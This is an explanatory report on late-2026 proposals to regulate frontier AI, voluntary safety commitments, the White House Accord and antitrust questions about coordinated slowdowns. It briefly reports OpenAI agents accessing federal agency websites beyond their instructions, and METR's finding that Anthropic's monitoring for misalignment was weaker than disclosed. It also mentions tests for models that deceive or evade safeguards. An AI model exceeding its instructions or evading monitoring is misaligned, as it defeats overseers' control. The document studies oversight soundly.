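Google's version, proposed in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), is a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would pay for it, and a federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department, would supervise it. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google doesn't say which group would have the majority. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, this could mean a model that took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Later, the test would be whether the model could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical,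 biological or nuclear weapons.

In its early years FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had kept to its framework and done appropriate testing. Audits of whether models meet common safety standards would begin once those standards exist.

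The audits would also be fairly gentle. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, the developer could respond to their findings before the report became final, and FARO would receive the report in confidence. Like Responsible Care's audits, they would at first check procedures rather than results.

It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google also doesn't describe any power to stop a release. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues interpret the pre-release step as self-certification.

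Two of the precedents Google lists are also a rather poor fit. The American Medical Association doesn't license doctors, and most doctors haven't joined it. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 because the accounting profession's self-regulation had failed to prevent scandals such as Enron.

### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chairman, published a much tougher plan. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body under which someone other than the developer would test the model. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious dangers, and could look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them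 secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

Industry would provide most of the regulator's money, and the federal government would oversee it. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States, which would amount to licensing by a private body. The regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

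Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the report as carried by Claims Journal, described a new regulator that would answer to the SEC and a larger role for both Wall Street and Silicon Valley in setting safety standards. The report did not specify who would pay, who would sit on the board, which tests a model would face, or whether failing them would stop its release.

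The SEC is an odd choice to supervise an AI regulator. It can oversee FINRA because its staff understand securities markets, but they have no comparable knowledge of biology or computer security and might not notice if the regulator's tests were poor. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would learn military secrets and that foreign spies would try hard to infiltrate it, a problem FINRA has never had.

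### The plan without the government

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The three companies then decided to proceed without government oversight. In September, they were tentatively calling their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

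The regulator would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies haven't published how it would be funded, who would sit on its board or what enforcement powers it would have. By early December 2026, they had not announced a launch, and no statute or executive order had created a federal version.

Leaving out the government changes the model a great deal, because a broker has to belong to FINRA, whereas a developer could leave the new authority and go on selling its models. Meta might not join. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a FINRA for AI, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, and Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta rejects the idea of review before release. If Meta stayed out, the other companies would still fear losing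 customers to it while they waited for test results.

Le360, a Moroccan news site, adds that even a body founded by the industry would need a law, partly to protect its members from antitrust claims. Without one, the authority could still do some good, for instance by setting common definitions of a safety incident so that the companies' records are easier to compare. But that is the work of a standards organisation, and comparing such a body with FINRA overstates its powers.

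### Anthropic's agency and Amodei's outline

Although Anthropic belongs to the September group, it has asked Congress for something stronger. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would put a government agency in charge. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of Google's initial figure) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

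These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each would also engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review. Google's auditors, by contrast, would see standard documents and report in private.

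Anthropic expects some developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator. As one remedy, it suggests that an agency rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so companies could still finance the system without each hiring its own evaluator.

The agency would have limited power to block models. Anthropic offers several options, and in the main one the agency could act only on particular violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict the model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could bar the agency from acting on its own estimate of the risk, or make it go to court first.

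Dario Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. Developers would assess a powerful model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The government could stop the training or release of a model whose abilities had passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety.

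Anthropic plans to try a waiting period itself, but for only 14 days. The shorter wait is understandable, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals a lead.

Amodei also opposes most exemptions. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and says that complying with it should not protect a developer from being sued. He is against trusting large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes that line with approval.

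But thezvi, an AI blogger, also asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. The blogger suspects that a developer such as Meta or xAI could easily write one that satisfied the letter of the law, and notes in the same post that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

The outline has won little political support so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei's blog post asks for a law, but Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, answered that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

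### One model under FARO and under a licensing agency

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 April. Its tests show the model could help a novice with some hard steps in making a dangerous virus. A filter blocked 97% of the harmful requests the developer tried.

Under FARO as Google first describes it, the company consults its own published framework, which calls for "robust" safeguards on such a model. Its managers decide that 97% is robust. They give the government early access, attest to FARO that they have followed the framework, and release the model on time. In October an auditor reviews the paperwork and finds that the company skipped a second round of filter tests it had promised. The company runs the tests and corrects its procedures, and a confidential report records the correction. The auditor has no reason to ask whether 97% was good enough.

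Under a licensing agency, the company applies on 1 March and government testers spend three weeks attacking the filter. They find that it often fails when a request mentions vaccine research, and that its real success rate is 85%. The agency refuses the licence. The company needs five weeks to fix the filter, the agency takes two more to check it, and the model goes on sale in the middle of May. A rival can't use the delay to release an untested model, because it needs a licence too.

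Licensing does better in this example, but only because the agency's testers were good. If the agency had four testers and ten applications, the model might wait until autumn, and medical researchers would lose months of useful work. If the testers never thought of vaccines, the agency would approve a dangerous model, and the public would trust the model more than it deserved. Something similar happened when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

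Hassabis's body would eventually work like the licensing agency, with industry money to hire better testers. Anthropic's June framework would probably let the developer release the model on 1 April, and the agency could act if an evaluator then found the filter inadequate. Amodei's November outline would allow the government to stop the model before its release.

### The capture charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, has warned of an AI "cartel" and told each company that wanted to slow down to do so by itself, Le360 reports. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has made the same accusation. He says guardrails are necessary and the dispute is "over who writes them", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and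 security* reports that Cohere signed an international safety declaration in November alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gomez evidently does not object to safety standards as such.

The developers' main reply is that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Anthropic's thresholds would exempt, for example, a firm with $200 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget. This answers the complaint that start-ups couldn't afford to comply, but a company about to catch up with the leaders would still come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. If the leaders had written the tests, they could have chosen ones that suited their own methods.

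An exempt company could also lose customers. Gruver, who favours self-regulation, predicts that no business or consumer would use an AI product not covered by the regulator's standards, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. Gruver means this as reassurance, but it would be alarming from Cohere's position, because a small developer might have to seek certification to keep its customers even though the law exempted it.

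Gruver also accuses the leading companies of trying to capture their regulator, but because they want a government agency, which he thinks would protect them from new competitors. A large developer can therefore face this accusation whichever regulator it supports. The plans are better judged by what each would let the companies control.

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that FARO's members would help fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which gives the board's industry members an argument against delay. Google's answer is federal supervision, including an ultimate veto. This partly addresses the concern, but a supervisor can't use its veto against a weakness it doesn't understand, and the September plan doesn't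 include a supervisor.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. A seller that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. Google's early audits would have this problem if developers chose their own auditors. A single testing body, as Hassabis proposes, mostly avoids it because a developer couldn't take its model elsewhere, though the developer could still press the body's board for easier tests. The Council would therefore use no industry money for deciding what counts as safe, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems a good compromise, since computing is a large part of the cost.

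Sacks proposes instead that each company slow down on its own, which is possible up to a point. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the companies that would take the most risks are the least likely to slow down voluntarily. A rule for every company solves that problem, but it can look like a cartel because it makes competitors slow down together.

The charge fits the September plan best, because three leading companies would write the standards with no one overseeing them. It fits Anthropic's proposals much less well, because a company that wanted a lenient regulator would be unlikely to ask for published outside reviews, fines that rise with its revenue, and continued exposure to lawsuits. Anthropic might still gain if rivals had to pay for precautions it already takes, but one reason for having a law is that some rivals now save money by skipping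 them.

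## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

None of the AI regulators that developers and the Treasury proposed in 2026 is operating yet. For now, how a frontier developer handles catastrophic risk depends largely on its own promises. Developers have made joint promises of this kind since 2023 and have kept some better than others.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the Biden White House. Among other things, they agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration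 Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Some of these promises were almost impossible to break. A company that agrees to "prioritize" research on the risks of AI to society can cite nearly any research as evidence that it has done so. But the companies said they intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress still hasn't replaced them.

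At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution could keep the risks low enough. This is probably the strongest promise the industry has made jointly, although each company chooses its own threshold.

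An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a voluntary commitment. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether it was.

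### How safety frameworks work, and how companies loosen them

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks are essentially sets of if-then rules. A company names an ability that would worry it, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add particular safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights.

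These rules affect what companies release. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Earlier that month, however, the company had narrowed the security standard for those protections to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. There may have been a good technical reason, because such insiders are extremely hard to stop, but Anthropic should expect some suspicion for weakening the standard shortly before having to meet it.

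In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its framework to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic, citing competition, dropped its well-known promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had rivals. By 2026 it had more to lose by keeping the promise. Anthropic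 seems to have drawn the right conclusion, that a rule of this kind has to bind everyone, and it has since asked Congress for one.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch with many leading US technology executives and then released the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Six executives signed the accord with him, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

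The signatories agreed that each company developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model breaks into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find.
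3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

Banks and public companies have used much the same structure for years. The National Law Review makes a reasonable case for it, arguing that a requirement to have effective controls and have them tested could stay useful long after a detailed technical rule had become obsolete. But that would be an argument for putting the four layers into law, which the signatories didn't do. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues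 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

#### What the signatories left out

The accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It originally had no deadlines either. A company doesn't have to publish its auditor's report, so the public may have only the company's word that it passed. The signatories also didn't settle who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or what a board committee has to do after a bad report. The accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to abandon a model that a company can't make safe enough.

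Avani Desai's objections are sound, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, and so has a commercial interest in strict standards for them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few risks and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The evaluator might also have helped design the controls it is judging. Under the accord, the evaluator's client could claim to have kept the same promise as a rival that let a hostile expert examine everything.

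David Sacks, Trump's adviser, nevertheless praised "a new level of transparency and accountability" and said that the accord made new legislation unnecessary, according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. Accountability to a board committee has some value, because directors can overrule a chief executive who is in a hurry. The claim of transparency is weaker, because a company may keep the audits secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

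The accord includes, near its end, the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The National Law Review considers this the most interesting line in the document because it would let Congress treat the accord as a first draft. But the line is weaker than its 2023 equivalent, in which the companies described their promises as something to keep until regulation arrived. In 2026, they and the president said only that regulation might be sensible at some point. On the same day, Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

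### The bill that the Senate did not pass

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had tried to pass a law making safety reviews compulsory, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

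Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The proposal would have settled most of the questions the signatories left open at the White House, including who sets the standard and who sees the evidence.

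Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill's failure therefore shows little about how many senators supported it. Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

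The complaint about haste is partly fair, because the bill didn't have a number yet and a unanimous consent request allows no amendments. But Cruz also told the Senate that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called that day for compulsory testing before release. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really put self-regulation ahead of their share price.

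### What has happened under the accord

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates for several steps. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that same date to review their compliance.

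These dates improve the accord, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also a little strange, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to check against, and it will write those standards itself. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar problem.

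The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could fill part of this gap if it launches, because it is supposed to certify auditors.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had met the eight 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

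A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its model weights, though it may have done so. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of their security from attackers. They could still disclose that an outside firm had tested it, and the study recommends disclosures that outsiders can verify.

A high total can also be misleading. If all eight commitments count equally, a company could score 87.5% by meeting the other seven while leaving its model weights completely unguarded, which would let anyone steal its most dangerous model.

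In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published since Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by copying the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks, which suggests that the criteria were not unreasonably strict. The companies mostly failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or which abilities would make them pause development. The study graded only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

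The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* depends more on judgment. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies after reviewing public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its preparations to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so a developer might reasonably distrust its choice of questions. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that voluntary commitments work best on companies already inclined to keep them.

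All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. This probably makes secretive companies look worse than they are, but it can also make a company that publishes a lot look better than it is, as outsiders found when they looked more closely at Anthropic.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models. In one, it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published a review of that claim in October 2026.

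METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This matters because models will become more capable. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

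An index built on public evidence would have missed this. But METR could write the review only because Anthropic showed it some unflattering material and accepted published criticism, which is much more than the accord requires. The review is about the best example so far of what an external audit could do, though the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could choose a more lenient one next time.

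### Models that companies delayed or cancelled

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes apply its own standards when that is expensive. The company announced the cancellation on 28 September, a day before the White House lunch. That weekend it had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. A sceptic could attribute the announcement to public relations, since releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have looked bad that week. Both explanations may be true. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation probably cost it some weeks of sales.

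Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which costs it revenue more directly.

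In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The small effect isn't surprising, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate leaves out the delay's other benefit, which is six weeks for Anthropic to fix its security before it has a more dangerous model to protect. But it does show that even a sincere company can do little to slow the industry by itself.

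### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The second layer of the accord depends on employees being willing to report bad news. On 9 October, ten days after Brockman signed, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust".

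The three fired researchers dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

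Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company that works with outside evaluators needs confidentiality rules. But the dismissals could do damage even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the researchers' remaining colleagues can't check it either. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. The accord gives OpenAI's safety staff far less protection than Congress gave Boeing's engineers in 2020.

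### When a broken promise breaks the law

A voluntary commitment usually isn't a contract, so a member of the public can't sue a company simply for failing to keep one. The company may still be liable if its promise deceived somebody.

Under federal consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order, and breaking that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. States have their own versions of this law, including the one New Mexico used against Meta.

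Investors have separate protection. If a company lies to them about safety and its share price falls when the truth comes out, it may have to compensate them, though they normally have to show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the first crash.

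The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic has applied to do. Buyers can sue it over a material false statement in its offering documents without proving intent. A law that shields many companies' forecasts from investor lawsuits also doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic reportedly warns in its prospectus of existential risks to humanity, so investors would find it hard to claim they weren't told of them, but that warning would not excuse a false statement about its safety precautions.

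How easily the accord can be enforced depends largely on how companies word their statements. Courts tend to dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" is more specific, but it is a statement about the future, and missing the date doesn't prove that the company was lying when it set it. If a company says that an independent auditor has tested its controls, and none has, that is a false statement of fact. So the accord may become easier to enforce once companies start claiming to have complied with it. Their lawyers will know this too, and will probably prefer vague words like "robust" to specific numbers.

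A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to stop training, and anyone who read the new policy could see what the company now promised. California's law on frontier AI partly addresses this. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

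Deception law also mainly protects people who relied on the promise, such as customers and shareholders. If a criminal uses a poorly guarded model to shut down a hospital, the patients probably never read the developer's safety framework, so a claim that it misled them would fail and they would have to sue over the harm itself.

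## The request for an exemption from antitrust law

A developer that keeps a safety promise may lose customers to rivals that made no such promise. Developers could avoid this by agreeing with each other to slow down, but American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the US government to allow some such coordination. His request is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer asking for an exemption from a law that already applies to it.

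### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements are illegal "per se", and a court will condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Examples are price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, meaning what they make or sell.

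Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause might count as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would be much more likely to accept the second.

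Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not overrule that decision. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That seems optimistic, since bad engineering can also kill outsiders, as when a bridge collapses.

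Section 1 covers only agreements, so Anthropic can delay its own models for as long as it likes. A company that makes an illegal agreement may have to pay three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's ability to build its own successors could grow faster than the work of making it safe. The essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

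The antitrust problems come from the second step, and Amodei admitted that parts of it would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials wouldn't need to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

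Miller (2026) describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Companies that discuss such limits will presumably want to agree on some, so an antitrust waiver that covered only discussion would be of little use.

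Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, Miller reports. They supported slowing down more than they supported the waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

Congress was already considering a smaller exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI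 antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The reported list of information that companies could share does not cover agreements to train models more slowly.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, must each decide whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better for the company.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash slows down** | 3 each | Ash 1, Birch 4 |
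| **Ash races** | Ash 4, Birch 1 | 2 each |

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, each choose whether to race or slow down. If Birch slows down, Ash gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch races, Ash gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Ash does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for Birch. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Real developers describe something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July 2026 statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

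A promise to slow down won't help, because each company gains by breaking it. But suppose they sign a contract that fines a company 2 points for racing. A company that races alone now gets 2 points, less than the 3 it would get if both slowed down. If the other company races, it gets 0 points by racing too and 1 by slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down and get 3 points each, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 point would work, as long as somebody can detect racing.

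Suppose instead that Ash and Birch make cement, and the numbers stay the same. Racing means cutting prices to win customers, and slowing down means keeping prices high. Each company is tempted to undercut the other, and both would gain from a binding agreement not to, which would be a cartel. Antitrust law deliberately leaves the companies stuck at 2 points each, because their competition gives everyone else cheap cement.

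The table counts only the two companies. When they slow down together, their combined score rises from 4 to 6. If their customers lose 5 points because products are more expensive or worse, society loses 3 overall. If slowing down also prevents accidents that would have taken 8 points from other people, society gains 5. An agreement between AI developers would probably have both effects, since customers would wait longer for better models and everyone would face less risk. It could also save the developers a lot of money on computing, so a chief executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe could also profit from the agreement.

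David Sacks, the Trump adviser who told developers to slow down by themselves, in effect disputes the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which he says that customers already punish unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to huge liability. Suppose he is right and the payoff from racing alone is only 2.5. Ash would then slow down if it expected Birch to do so, though it would still race if it expected Birch to race. The companies wouldn't need fines, only reassurance about each other, which outside evaluators might be able to provide. Sacks's argument is less plausible for accidents so large that the developer couldn't pay for them. He also suggests that Amodei and Altman could agree not to build superintelligence. Taken literally, that is the kind of agreement that Section 1 is most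 likely to prohibit.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

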